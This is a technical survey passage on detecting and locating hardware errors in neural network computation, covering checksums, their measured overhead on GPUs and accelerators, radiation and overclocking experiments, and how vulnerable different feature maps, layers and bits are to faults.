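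Xie and colleagues' method, statistical ABFT, compares the sums for each column, counts the differences above a size limit and repeats the computation only if there are too many. They chose the limits so that accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point. The circuits for the method increased a simulated chip's area by 1.4% and its power by 1.8%. The chip could then run at a lower voltage and tolerate the resulting errors, which saved up to 36% of the energy compared with earlier methods, but only 2% to 3% in the sensitive parts.

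These savings come from avoiding repeated work, so they depend on frequent errors, as on a chip deliberately run at low voltage. At natural soft error rates, a strict integer check needs hardly any more computation. It also avoids the risk that limits chosen for one error pattern and one test set let a harmful error through.

### Random factors and deliberate bit flips

In the late 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for matrix products that makes no assumptions about the pattern of errors. To check whether $C = AB$, the program chooses a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or about $3n^2$ MACs for $n \times n$ matrices, compared with $n^3$ for recomputing the product.

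Suppose a row of $C$ contains a wrong number. In that row, the difference between the two sides is the error times its random factor, plus the contributions of any other errors. Whatever the other factors are, at most one of this factor's two possible values, 0 and 1, can make the difference zero. The test therefore misses any pattern of errors with probability at most one half, and 20 independent tests all miss it with probability less than one in a million. This guarantee holds for exact arithmetic, but with floating-point numbers an error must also exceed the threshold to be detected.

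A plain sum is the same calculation with every factor fixed at 1, so errors of +8 and −8 always cancel. The filter checksum can use random factors too. With factors of 3 and 5, the summed filter in the small example is 3 × [1, 0] + 5 × [2, 1] = [13, 5]. At the second position it gives 13 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 41, which matches the weighted sum of the outputs, 3 × 2 + 5 × 7. If the outputs change from 2 and 7 to 10 and −1, their plain sum is still 9, but their weighted sum is 25 instead of 41.

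If the factors come from a range of 65,536 values, a single test misses an error in the outputs with a probability of at most 1 in 65,536. All the sums need 16 more bits but still fit in 64. For the example layer, recalculating the summed filter takes 73,728 MACs for each new set of factors, and weighting the outputs takes 401,408 MACs instead of the same number of additions. Napolean and colleagues use random plus and minus signs in a similar way.

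In *Repair Brain Damage*, Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026) adjust a layer's weights so that certain weighted sums of its outputs are always zero, which makes a separate checksum unnecessary. They argue that the errors this check misses have measure zero, meaning roughly that a random error with continuous values almost never leaves the sums at exactly zero. But bit flips cause discrete changes, which can cancel exactly. In their experiment, the outputs of a small network's first layer had to add up to zero, and errors of +8 and −8 in two outputs would leave that sum unchanged.

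Deliberate faults are a much harder problem than random ones because an attacker can choose which bits to flip. They can flip bits in a memory chip by reading neighbouring rows very often. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) cites several papers on such attacks, including *DeepHammer*, which uses a targeted chain of bit flips to ruin a network. Suppose two filters have the weights 4 and 12 in the same place. Flipping the bit worth 8 in both weights changes them to 12 and 4. Their sum is still 16, so the filter checksum, the input checksum and the combined checksum all pass for every image. Two random flips in the example layer's stored weights would cancel like this in only about one case in 9,300.

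Random factors stop this attack only if the attacker cannot learn them and the program computed the weighted sum from intact weights. If the program recomputes the sum after the attacker has changed the weights, both sides of the check include the change and still match. The factors and the sum therefore have to be stored in memory that the attacker can neither read nor alter.

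## Measured cost and coverage of convolution checksums

The combined checksum adds less than 1% to the number of operations in a typical convolutional layer, but measured running times rose by roughly 4% to 23%. Moving data accounts for most of the difference. The timings for whole convolutional networks come from chips released between 2016 and 2018, while most measurements from 2025 and 2026 concern language models. Coverage is harder to measure than running time, because real errors are rare and artificial ones are usually the kind the check was designed to detect.

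### Running time on GPUs

Hari and colleagues timed the convolutional layers of three image classifiers, VGG16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on two Nvidia GPUs. One was part of the Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and similar machines, and processed two images at a time. The other was a desktop GPU with about ten times the computing speed, and processed eight at a time. They fixed the clock speeds, ran each layer 200 times and averaged the times. They left out the first layer of each network, which Nvidia's library ran inefficiently.

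When separate programs did the convolution, the sums and the activation, calculating and comparing the sums added 4% to 20% to the running time. Separating the rescaling and activation from the convolution also added a lot of time, because the chip had to write large intermediate results to memory and read them back. Fusing all the steps into one program avoids these transfers, but the vendor's library was closed, so the team wrote a program that did only the additional summing and added its running time to that of the library's own fused program. This gave an estimated overhead of 6% to 23% for the combined checksum on the Jetson. A real fused program could be faster than this estimate, because the totals would already be in registers, or slower, because the sums would take up registers that the convolution needs.

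A year later, Kosaian and Rashmi could measure a fused check because they worked with CUTLASS, an open-source Nvidia library for matrix products. On Nvidia's T4, with one high-definition image at a time, checking each whole layer added 5.3% to the running time of Wide-ResNet-50, a large image classifier. It added 17% for Coral, a tiny network that filters video frames before a larger network examines them. Both figures are close to the range that Hari and colleagues had estimated, although the chip and number format differed. Using the faster of a whole-layer check and a per-thread check for each layer reduced the overhead to 3.5% for Wide-ResNet-50 and 4.6% for Coral. Kosaian and Rashmi measured only running time and injected no errors.

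### Why moving data takes longer than adding it up

The T4 can perform 65 trillion operations a second in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic and move 320 billion bytes a second to or from memory. At these peak speeds, the example layer would take the following times, in microseconds:

| | 3×3 filters | 1×1 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| Moving inputs, weights and outputs | 4.2 | 3.8 |
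| Reading inputs and outputs again for a separate check | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Arithmetic and data movement overlap, so the slower one determines the running time. With 3×3 filters, a separate check would increase the running time by about half, although it adds only about 1% to the operations. With 1×1 filters, it would almost double the running time. Real layers do not reach peak speed, so the percentages are lower in practice. Summing the outputs inside the convolution program eliminates two thirds of the additional reading, and calculating the next layer's window sums there as well eliminates the rest.

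Hari and colleagues found that checking the outputs took proportionally longer for ResNet-50, which has many 1×1 layers, than for the other two networks. Summing the outputs usually took longer than summing the inputs, because the raw 32-bit outputs take up four times as much memory as the 8-bit inputs. The checks slowed the desktop GPU more than the Jetson. The desktop GPU had ten times the computing speed but only five times the memory bandwidth.

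Newer chips can make this worse. The T4 has 5.9 times the arithmetic speed of its predecessor, the P4, but only 1.7 times the memory bandwidth. Larger images help because the chip loads the filters once and uses them more often. In ResNet-50, the average number of operations per byte rises from 72 for small images of 224×224 pixels to 122 for high-definition images. Its individual layers range from 1 to 511 operations per byte, which is why Kosaian and Rashmi choose the check for each layer separately. In their tests on square matrices, the thread checks had up to 6.5 times less overhead than the whole-layer check when memory limited the speed, and up to 14 times more overhead when arithmetic limited it.

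### One tile too many

The filter checksum does not read the inputs a second time, but it enlarges the convolution. Hari and colleagues measured this on a layer with a 112×112 input, 64 input channels and 3×3 filters, varying the number of filters. Adding the eight filters that their version needs could double the running time. The running time rose in sharp jumps, probably because the convolution had to start another tile. An overhead calculated from the number of filters would miss these jumps.

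Across VGG16, the larger convolutions added 42% to the running time. The team then tested two published versions of the network that other researchers had pruned by removing unimportant filters. The overhead fell to 2% in the version that ranked filters within each layer and to 10% in the version that ranked them across the whole network. Pruning can therefore make room for the checksum filters, but it may not do so in other networks, because the result depends on how close each layer is to the edge of a tile. Developers would have to choose the number of filters with the checksum in mind and time the result on the actual chip.

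### Ordinary processors and batches of 64

Zhao and colleagues ran their checks on a supercomputer whose machines each have two Intel Xeon processors, with 64 images per batch. The software chose the fastest convolution method for each layer. They also forced it to use matrix products and added conventional matrix checksums, for comparison. No errors occurred in these runs:

| Network | Convolution checksums | Matrix checksums |
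|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | under 4% | 27.9% |
| VGG-19 | under 4.5% | 45.8% |
| YOLOv2 | under 8% | 57.5% |
| ResNet-18 | under 5% | 61.2% |

The two columns have different baselines because the software could choose its method only in the first. When Zhao and colleagues also restricted the software to matrix products for their own checks, the overhead was still below 6% for all four networks. They implemented the matrix checksums themselves from a published method, and a better-tuned version might have been faster, although Hari and colleagues found similar overheads on GPUs.

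The team then injected errors at the source-code level into a randomly chosen row (one image's feature maps) or column (one filter's feature maps) of a layer's output and let the program repair them. They made one pass per layer of a network, damaging a different layer each time. Detection and repair together added less than 9% to the running time. Deciding for each layer whether to try the row scheme before the full one cut repair time by 40% to 60%, for example from 1.55% to 0.72% of the running time in YOLOv2. The row scheme made nearly 90% of the repairs in AlexNet and VGG-19.

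Those repairs have low overhead only because the batch is large. The row scheme's two additional images add little work to a batch of 64, but for a single image they take twice the work of the layer. The result is therefore a poor guide to the overhead of repairs in a car that processes each camera image as it arrives. The relative overhead of detection depends much less on batch size, since most of its work is adding up inputs and outputs, which grows in proportion to the convolution.

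The injected errors also had exactly the shape that the repair schemes assume. The experiment measured repair time, but not how often a real fault would damage the output in some other way.

### Flipping single bits

Hari and colleagues tested error detection on a convolutional layer from ResNet-18. They set every input and weight to 1, then flipped one random bit in the inputs, the filters or the outputs. The filter checksum detected every flip in the outputs and in the filters that were not just zero padding, but none in the inputs. The combined checksum detected errors in all three places. These results follow from the algebra, so the experiment mainly confirmed that the programs worked as intended.

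The combined checksum can fail when an input channel's weights add up to zero. The constant values ruled this out, because with every weight set to 1, each channel's weights add up to 576 in this layer. A trained network has positive and negative weights, so some of its channel sums may be close to zero. In integer arithmetic a small nonzero sum is enough for detection, but in floating-point arithmetic the difference may fall below the threshold.

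A single flipped bit also represents only some hardware errors. The gate-level simulations of Tung and colleagues produced several other kinds of wrong results, including zeros, infinities and undefined numbers. The filter checksum misses a fault that sets a whole block of outputs to zero, including those of the checksum filters, because the program then compares zero with zero. The combined checksum would detect this fault because the program calculates the expected total separately. The simulations used permanent faults, so they do not show how often a particle strike would set a whole block to zero.

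### Neutron beams

For a more realistic test, Hari and colleagues put GPUs in particle beams at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England and at Los Alamos in the United States. The GPUs ran convolutions without activation, again with all inputs set to 1, and compared each output with the known result. Error correction was always on in main memory. With on-chip error correction off, both checks clearly reduced the rate of undetected wrong outputs. Some errors got past the filter checksum, but none got past the combined one. The checks also reported errors a few times when the output was correct, possibly because a particle had disturbed the checking program itself. In a real system, this would cause an unnecessary rerun.

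With on-chip error correction on, as it would normally be in a safety-critical system, the team tested only the combined checksum. It detected every wrong output, but there were few. If a check misses a share $m$ of all errors, the probability that it catches $n$ errors in a row is $(1-m)^n$, which drops to 5% when $m$ is about $3/n$. After 30 errors without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. It takes about 300 errors without a miss to support a claim of 99% coverage, the figure in the strictest level of the road-vehicle standard.

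Because the inputs were constant, a particle strike that made the chip read the wrong address would probably have fetched another 1 and left the output correct. In a real network, the same fault would usually give a wrong result, so the experiment could not test how well the checksum handles this kind of error. The team also excluded some corrupted outputs because the damage seemed to have occurred after the check, probably while another program was comparing the output with the known result. Excluding them is reasonable, but it depends on the team's own interpretation of the evidence.

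dos Santos, Pimenta and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Increasing the Reliability of Convolutional Neural Networks on GPUs*, studied networks that detect objects in images, and protected them with matrix checksums. According to Libano and colleagues, this method, together with a new check for pooling layers, which shrink feature maps, corrected more than 90% of the critical errors. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study by the same group, from 2017, in which matrix checksums could correct 50% to 60% of the corruptions that radiation caused. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the later one counts only critical errors and includes the additional check. Neither is a detection rate, since a checksum can detect many errors that it cannot correct.

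Rech, one of the group, showed in slides on these tests that crashes were more common than silent corruptions on all the GPUs they tested, with error correction on or off. Many of the silent corruptions did not change which objects the network detected. Checksums do not protect against crashes, but a system can detect a crash without them. The group's raw data are public, and *Convolutional neural network errors*, by dos Santos, provides the errors recorded in the beam and those from fault injection. Other researchers can use the beam errors to inject error patterns that radiation caused.

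### Faults that stay in programmable chips

On a reprogrammable chip, a bit flip in the configuration memory changes the circuit itself, so every later calculation may be wrong until the chip reloads its configuration. Libano and colleagues ran ten matrix products after each injected fault. In over 90% of cases with errors, all ten products had errors of the same type, such as a damaged row or column.

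When these repeated errors damaged a full row or column of every block in a software simulation of VGG16 on an array of 256×256 units, the network misclassified its input every time, whichever layer the fault started in. Rerunning the layer would not help, so a failed check has to trigger a reload of the circuit.

The team suspects that the 2.6% of faults their single-sum check missed were in the connections to the module, in control signals or in the checking circuit. An experiment that duplicated a different circuit detected at most 96.1% of faults, which suggests that such faults limit any form of redundancy. The single-sum check also raised a false alarm in 2.39% of cases. The array had only 4×4 units, and the checking circuit made up much of it. The check needs $3N+3$ adders and one multiplier for an array of $N \times N$ units. At $N=256$, that is 771 adders for 65,536 units, so a much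 smaller share of faults would hit the checking circuit.

A checksum also does not show which unit is broken, which engineers need to know to route work around a permanently damaged one. Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe (2026), in *FLARE*, propose a short test for chips in which each unit stores one weight. If a stored weight is wrong by $e$, the column's result is wrong by $e$ times the input to that unit. The same error in any row would change the result by the same amount if every row had the same input, so the test uses inputs such as 3, 5 and 7, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1. If the result is off by 10, the fault is in the second row, because 5 is the only input that divides 10, and the weight is off by 2.

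If the weight is off by 3 instead, the difference is 15, which both 3 and 5 divide. A second test with the inputs 1, 2 and 3 then identifies the row. It gives a difference of 6, and only the second row can produce the ratio 6/15 = 2/5. A single flipped bit always changes a weight by a power of two, so one test with odd inputs is enough. For 16-bit numbers and arrays of up to 256×256 units, one test finds the right row with a probability above 98%, even for errors of arbitrary size. In simulation, each test takes at most two additional clock cycles. It covers only faulty weight registers, and at most one in each column.

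### Running a chip faster than its rated speed

Marty and colleagues needed the combined checksum when they ran reprogrammable chips faster than their rated speed, because no single higher speed was safe. More than eight boards of the same model began to make errors at different speeds. Inputs with many leading zeros caused errors only at higher speeds, because they use shorter paths through the arithmetic circuits.

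The team collected about five million wrong values from AlexNet at speeds that caused around 100 errors per image. Most differed from the correct value in a single bit, and 67% of the flips were in the highest three of 16 bits. In a software simulation with this pattern, 20 errors per image in the last convolutional layer caused more than 10% of images to be misclassified. Because the flips are concentrated in a few bits, errors are also more likely to cancel. If two errors occur in the same tile and flips in either direction are equally common, they cancel in the total about 1 time in 12, compared with 1 in 32 if the flips were spread evenly over 16 bits. The report on the experiment does not give the number of errors that the checksum missed.

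Reruns hardly reduce the speed gain. If the chip runs 36% faster and one tile in 500 fails, roughly the highest failure rate the team accepted, reruns add less than 1% to the running time. This holds even for the shortest tiles, which take less time than the two clock-speed changes each rerun needs. The advantage would disappear only if about one in ten of the shortest tiles failed, or one in four of the longest. In a follow-up article, *Safe Overclocking for CNN Accelerators through Algorithm-Level Error Detection*, the method raised the throughput of a larger board by up to 60%.

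Smaller tiles take less time to repeat but require more checking. Libano and colleagues worked out the best compromise for matrix products. If an $M \times M$ product consists of blocks of size $B$, and one error occurs in every $R$ products, the average work for each product is

$$\left(\frac{M^3}{B^3}+\frac{1}{R}\right)\left(B^3+H(B)\right), \qquad H(B)=3B^2+2B+1$$

The first bracket is the number of blocks plus the average number repeated, and $H(B)$ is the number of operations to check one block. For $M=256$, checking the whole product adds 1.2% and checking blocks of 64 adds 4.7%. The smaller blocks take less work overall only if errors occur more often than once in 28 products. This may happen on an overclocked chip, but at natural error rates one check for the whole product is best.

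### Transformers and accelerators since 2025

Checksums suit transformers well in principle because transformers mostly compute matrix products. Altenbernd and colleagues list the parts that multiply data by fixed weights, including the projections that prepare the data for attention, the layers between the attention steps and the final layer that predicts the next word. Software can sum these weights in advance. The matrices often have thousands of rows, so an extra row rarely slows the computation as much as it does in a convolution with 128 filters. However, language models mostly use floating-point numbers, so the check needs a threshold and misses small errors.

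Attention itself is harder to protect. The chip multiplies two matrices that depend on the text, the queries and the keys. It applies softmax to the product, turning each row into positive numbers that add up to 1, and then multiplies the result by a third matrix, the values. Because softmax is not linear, conventional checksums have to test the two products separately and leave the step between them unprotected. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) presents a checksum that covers all three matrices and softmax with a single comparison. It increases the area of an attention accelerator by 5.3% and its energy use by less than 1.9%. These figures are for a special circuit, and software on a GPU would have different overheads.

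*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) argues against checking every layer of a language model, because memory speed already limits these models, checksums need additional memory accesses, and later layers correct many errors by themselves. It proposes checking only the layers where errors reduce accuracy most, and reports that this restores most of the lost accuracy with a fraction of the work of full protection. But it estimates the work by counting arithmetic operations, which leaves out the additional memory accesses. Such estimates can be misleading. In convolutions, checksums that added less than 1% to the operations increased running time by up to 23%.

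The memory traffic a check adds depends on what the model is doing. When it writes text one word at a time, a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs reads 16.8 million weights per word. A check with precomputed sums reads only about 12,000 more numbers, less than 0.1%. When the model reads a prompt of 4,096 words at once, it uses the same weights for all of them. The inputs and outputs then take up as much memory as two more weight matrices, and a separate check has to read them all again. Computing the sums during the multiplication therefore matters most in this phase, as it does for convolutions.

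## Which parts of a network are most vulnerable

Checksums protect every convolution in the same way, whether or not an error there would change the network's answer. Selective hardening relies on most errors being harmless and most of the harmful ones coming from a small part of the network, so an engineer has to find that part first.

### How processor designers chose what to protect

In the early 2000s, processor designers could add error-correcting codes, sturdier circuits or duplicate units almost anywhere on a chip, but each addition used area and power and reduced speed. They decided which structures to protect using the architectural vulnerability factor, the probability that a fault in a structure causes an error in the program's output. The branch predictor, which guesses which instructions come next, has a factor of 0% because a wrong guess only wastes time. The program counter,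 which holds the address of the current instruction, has a factor of nearly 100%.

Designers can estimate this factor without injecting faults by simulating the processor and tracking how long each bit holds something the program still needs. If a register receives a value in cycle 10 of a 100-cycle run and the program last reads it in cycle 40, the register is vulnerable for 30% of the run. For a processor similar to Intel's Itanium 2, the estimates were 28% for the queue of waiting instructions and 9% for the execution units.

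The error rate is the rate of bit flips multiplied by the fraction of flips that cause errors. A chip with 200,000 unprotected bits at 0.001 FIT each has a flip rate of 200 FIT, more than the 114 FIT that IBM allowed for silent errors in its Power4 systems. If only 28% of the flips cause errors, the error rate is 56 FIT and the chip meets that target without protection.

This method would greatly overestimate how vulnerable a neural network is. A convolutional layer uses nearly every value it calculates, so the method would count almost all of them as needed, even though most wrong values do not change the network's decision.

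### Two probabilities for each feature map

Mahmoud and colleagues calculate the vulnerability $V_i$ of feature map $i$ from two probabilities:

$$V_i = O_i \times P_i, \qquad V_{\text{network}} = \sum_i V_i$$

$O_i$ is the probability that an error arises in feature map $i$, and $P_i$ is the probability that such an error changes the network's top-ranked class. Assuming that error-correcting codes protect the memory and that every multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) is equally likely to go wrong, $O_i$ is the feature map's share of the network's MACs.

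Suppose a network has only two feature maps, both 56×56 with 64 input channels. One comes from a 3×3 filter and the other from a 1×1 filter. The propagation probabilities are made up:

| | 3×3 filter | 1×1 filter |
|---|---|---|
| MACs | 1,806,336 | 200,704 |
| Probability of origin | 90% | 10% |
| Probability of propagation | 1% | 5% |
| Vulnerability | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Share of the total | 64% | 36% |

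The first map is more vulnerable than the second because errors arise in it nine times as often, although each error in the second map is five times as likely to change the decision.

Testing feature maps is a compromise between testing single output values and testing whole layers. ResNet-50 has 53 convolutional layers, 26,560 feature maps and 11.1 million output values. Testing each value would take far too long, and the results would depend on where an object appears in the image. If a car moves to the left, different output values in the same feature maps respond to it.

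### Measuring propagation

In their earlier work on HarDNN, Mahmoud and colleagues tried to avoid fault injection with six shortcuts, such as ranking feature maps by their largest value or by how strongly the network's output depends on them. In the 2021 paper they concluded that none came close enough to the results of fault injection.

Injecting every possible fault is rarely feasible. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) count 9.4 million possible injections for ResNet8, a tiny image classifier, and 232 million for a mid-sized vision transformer, so experimenters inject a random sample of faults. For each trial, Mahmoud and colleagues chose a random image that the network normally classifies correctly, flipped one random bit of one random value in the feature map, and checked whether the top-ranked class changed. They estimated $P_i$ as the share of trials in which it changed.

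Ranking feature maps by injecting errors takes a long time because, on average, fewer than 1 in 100 injections changes the network's decision. Suppose the true probabilities for two feature maps are 1% and 1.5%. After 640 injections into each, the expected numbers of changed decisions are about 6 and 10, but chance typically shifts each by about 3, so the ranking could easily be wrong. After 12,288 injections into each, the expected numbers are 123 and 184, with typical deviations of 11 and 14, and the order is clear. Mahmoud and colleagues used 12,288 injections per feature map as their reference, a total of 855 million for seven networks.

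### The average change in loss

An injection that leaves the decision unchanged still reveals something if it makes the network less certain. Mahmoud and colleagues measure this with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Developers normally use it in training. The average change in loss for a feature map is

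$$\Delta L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|L_{\text{correct run}}-L_i\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of injections and $L_i$ is the loss after injection $i$.

Suppose the network assigns 83% probability to "car" for a picture of a car, so the loss is 0.19. If an error lowers this probability to 11% and the network chooses "truck", the loss rises by 2.02 to 2.21. If another error instead lowers the probability from 83% to 58%, the network still chooses "car", but the loss rises by 0.36. The count of changed decisions would be 1 for the first error and 0 for the second.

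On average, using the change in loss took 3.2 times fewer injections to come within 1% of the reference ranking. The gain ranged from 1.3 times for ShuffleNet to 9.4 times for ResNet-50, which needed 384 injections per feature map instead of 3,584, or about 10 million in total instead of 95 million. Neither method came within 1% for VGG19, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared them at 2.5% for that network.

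The change in loss can rank feature maps, but it is not a probability, so it cannot predict how often the network will be wrong. The ranking could also be wrong. Suppose every error in one feature map changes the loss by 0.1 but never changes the decision, while 4% of the errors in another map change the loss by 2.02 and the rest do nothing. The first map ranks as more vulnerable because its average is 0.1 and the second's is 0.08, although the second is the one that causes wrong decisions. The close agreement with the reference ranking suggests that such cases were uncommon in the networks tested.

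Bires and colleagues also reduce the number of injections, by grouping the values in each layer into ranges where a given bit flip has a similar effect. In floating-point formats, that effect depends heavily on the original value. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, but turns 3 into almost zero. The method injects more faults into ranges that are common or hard to predict, and weights the results by how often each range occurs. For ResNet8, this took 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and over seven hours for an earlier sampling method. The estimated failure rates stayed within one percentage point of those from injecting every fault.

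### How unequal the parts are

In the seven networks that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, fewer than 33% of the feature maps accounted for more than 76% of the vulnerability on average. A feature map in this group was therefore, on average, over six times as vulnerable as one outside it. In ResNet-50, the vulnerable maps were spread over many layers, so duplicating a few whole layers would miss many of them. In MobileNet, vulnerability is uneven partly because a few large feature maps take up most of the arithmetic.

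Vulnerability differs even more between whole networks. Measured by the change in loss, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was about 164 times as vulnerable as ResNet-50, although both were trained on the same images. The number of wrong decisions does not necessarily differ by the same factor.

Training also affects how vulnerable a network is. Jonckers and colleagues injected faults into a simulated 8-bit chip running small networks. When LeNet, an early convolutional network, classified handwritten digits with 98.6% accuracy, at most about 2.5% of the faults in any group of registers changed its decision. When it classified colour photographs with 70.8% accuracy, the maximum was 30%. They attribute the difference to the lower accuracy. A less accurate network is often less certain of its decisions, so a small error can change them.

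Vulnerability also varies with the input image. *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* (2024) reports that some inputs were extremely sensitive to randomly placed bit flips, while others had close to zero vulnerability. A ranking of feature maps averages over these differences between images.

### Which layers matter most

Mahmoud and colleagues found that earlier layers were generally more vulnerable, which they explain by the number of later calculations that use their results. This is only a tendency. In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) injected faults into one layer at a time and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost:

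| Network | Most sensitive layer | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | second convolution | 58 |
| ResNet-18 | first convolution | 39 |
| SqueezeNet | first convolution | 32 |
| MobileNetV2 | a 1×1 convolution in an early block | 20 |
| VGG16 | final fully connected layer | 18 |

In these experiments, each value in the layer had a 1% chance of a bit flip, which would mean about 4,000 wrong outputs at once in the example layer. That fault rate may be realistic for a chip running at a very low voltage, but a particle strike damages far fewer values.

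The figures also measure only propagation, but how likely an error is to originate in each layer matters too. *Selective Hardening of CNNs based on Layer Vulnerability Estimation*, by Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues, tests a network that steers a car and counts a result as usable if the steering angle is within 5° of the correct one. A wrong output from the last layer, which only adds a bias, made the result unusable in 92% of cases, compared with 19% to 27% for the three convolutions. But the last layer takes 0.15 milliseconds to run, while the third convolution takes 85. If faults strike at random times, the third convolution therefore causes about 150 times as many unusable results as the last layer.

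### Which bits matter most

In the chip that Jonckers and colleagues simulated, the 32-bit accumulators, which hold the running totals, were the most vulnerable. In a small fully connected network, about 25% of the faults in the final accumulators changed the decision, while faults in the 8-bit registers for inputs and weights hardly ever did. A bit flip can change a 32-bit value by far more than an 8-bit one, and accumulators also hold their values for longer.

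In 32-bit floating-point networks, nearly all the danger comes from a few bits. In Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), more than 99% of the wrong decisions caused by flipped weight bits came from the highest exponent bit, and none came from the mantissa. Trained weights are usually close to zero, and the highest exponent bit of any number between −2 and 2 is 0, so flipping it makes the weight enormous. The next three exponent bits are almost always 1, so flipping one of them makes the weight almost zero, which usually does little harm.

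The share of wrong decisions caused by the highest exponent bit varies more between networks for bit flips in layer outputs than for flips in weights. For outputs, that bit caused 96% of the wrong decisions in ResNet-50, 40% in VGG-16 and 25% in AlexNet.

### Range checks

The dangerous errors in floating-point networks are so large that a simple range check can catch most of them. Before deployment, an engineer runs many images through the network and records the smallest and largest output of each layer. During use, the check flags any value outside these limits. Geissler and colleagues took the limits from 143,000 training images. The upper limits for the layers of ResNet-50 were between 1 and 45, so an output of 10³⁰ would be easy to spot.

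In tests that injected one random bit flip per image into three networks, the check flagged 98.9% to 100% of the flips that changed the decision without producing an infinite or undefined number. Many flagged errors in the outputs of VGG-16 and AlexNet were harmless. In VGG-16, 18% of the alarms for flipped outputs were for images that the network still classified correctly. Without faults, the check raised no alarms on the test images.

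A range check can also limit the damage without a rerun, by replacing an out-of-range value with either the limit or zero. Using zero worked much better for damaged weights, and reduced wrong decisions by a factor of more than 50. A damaged weight can push a whole feature map out of range. Replacing every value with the upper limit would make it look as if the network had found the map's feature everywhere in the image, whereas zeros remove the false signal.

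Range checks are much less useful for 8-bit networks. Quantization maps the normal range of a layer's values onto the numbers from −128 to 127, so normal values fill the whole range. A bit flip that changes 3 to 67 therefore produces an ordinary value. The format prevents huge errors, and the remaining errors, which Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to catch, look like normal data.

The 32-bit totals have more unused range before the chip reduces them to 8 bits. In the example layer, no correct total exceeds about 9.4 million in absolute value, while the register can hold 2.1 billion. A flip in any of the top seven bits would therefore always produce an impossible total. But a check could catch it only by running inside the convolution program, while the totals are still in the registers.

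### New images and other kinds of error

A ranking of feature maps is useful only if it holds for images the engineer has not tested. Mahmoud and colleagues split 50,000 images into 40,000 for the ranking and 10,000 for a test, then injected 10 million random errors per network using the test images. The share of harmful errors that arose in the top-ranked feature maps closely matched the prediction. This is good evidence that the ranking holds for new images of the same kind, but the test did not cover different conditions, such as using a network at night after training it on daylight photographs.

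AlexNet's feature maps were also ranked using two other kinds of error. One replaced an 8-bit value with a random one, and the other replaced a 32-bit floating-point value with a random one within the normal range. The total vulnerability rose from 0.0062 for single bit flips to 0.0116 for the first and 0.0155 for the second, but each feature map's share of it changed by less than 0.0001%. So the ranking may be correct even if the error rates are not. But this test covered only one network, and each error changed only one output value.

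### When one fault damages many outputs

Raasch, Biswas and colleagues (2015) calculated vulnerability factors for a modern microprocessor and found that they correlated well with beam tests on real hardware. In neural networks, it is harder to know what error to inject, because a single particle can damage many outputs of a layer.

In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) exposed two types of Nvidia GPU to neutron beams for the equivalent of more than 380,000 years of normal operation. Most of the corrupted matrix products had more than one wrong number. The errors formed lines, rectangular blocks or random patterns. Blocks occur when a particle disturbs the circuits that schedule groups of threads, which corrupts a whole tile of the result.

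Error-correcting memory mainly removed errors that affected a single value or a line of values. With it, the object detector YOLOv1 had 21% fewer silent corruptions, but the share of the remaining corruptions that changed what it detected rose from 8% to 61%. The ranking of feature maps assumes protected memory, so it is meant for the errors that remain, which on GPUs often affect many values.

The team then tried to reproduce the beam results for a newer detector, YOLOv3, by injecting faults in software. Single bit flips produced far too few harmful errors. A mixture of faults that included random values and errors in all 32 threads of a group produced 8.7 times as many harmful errors as single bit flips in 32-bit arithmetic and 3.5 times as many in 16-bit arithmetic, close to the shares measured in the beam. The match may be partly due to the choice of images, because the team used only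 images that had produced harmful errors in the beam.

In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) injected faults into a circuit simulation of an 8×8 systolic array in which each unit adds up one output value. Weights move along the rows and inputs move down the columns, so the units in a row apply the same filter at different positions, and the units in a column apply different filters at the same position. If a weight is damaged partway along a row, the units after that point use the wrong weight, and several values in one feature map may be wrong.

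A fault in a control bit can spread down a column of units. Each unit has a bit that makes it pass its total down the column, which should happen only before and after the calculation. If a particle sets this bit too early, the unit's total is replaced by that of the unit above. The bit then travels down the column and causes the same error in every unit below. A fault near the top can therefore damage up to eight feature maps at the same position. This breaks the assumption that each error affects only one feature map, but it also makes the fault easier to detect, because a check on any of the damaged maps could reveal it.

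Tonetto and colleagues compared such faults with bits flipped directly in software, for ten 8-bit networks and about 42 million injections in all. These are the shares of injected faults that changed the decision in six of the networks:

| Network | Software bit flips | Simulated circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T, a small vision transformer | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
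| ResNet-18 | 1.76% | 0.64% | 2.8 |
| ResNeXt64 | 1.02% | 0.19% | 5.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |

On average across the ten networks, software flips overstated vulnerability by a factor of 5.3. A software flip always changes a value in the network, whereas many faults in the circuit disappear before they reach the layer's output, for example because the chip multiplies a damaged weight by zero. The GPU experiments showed the opposite because they started from instructions whose results were already wrong and measured the harm those errors did. Software flips can therefore overstate how many faults reach the output and understate the damage done by those that do.

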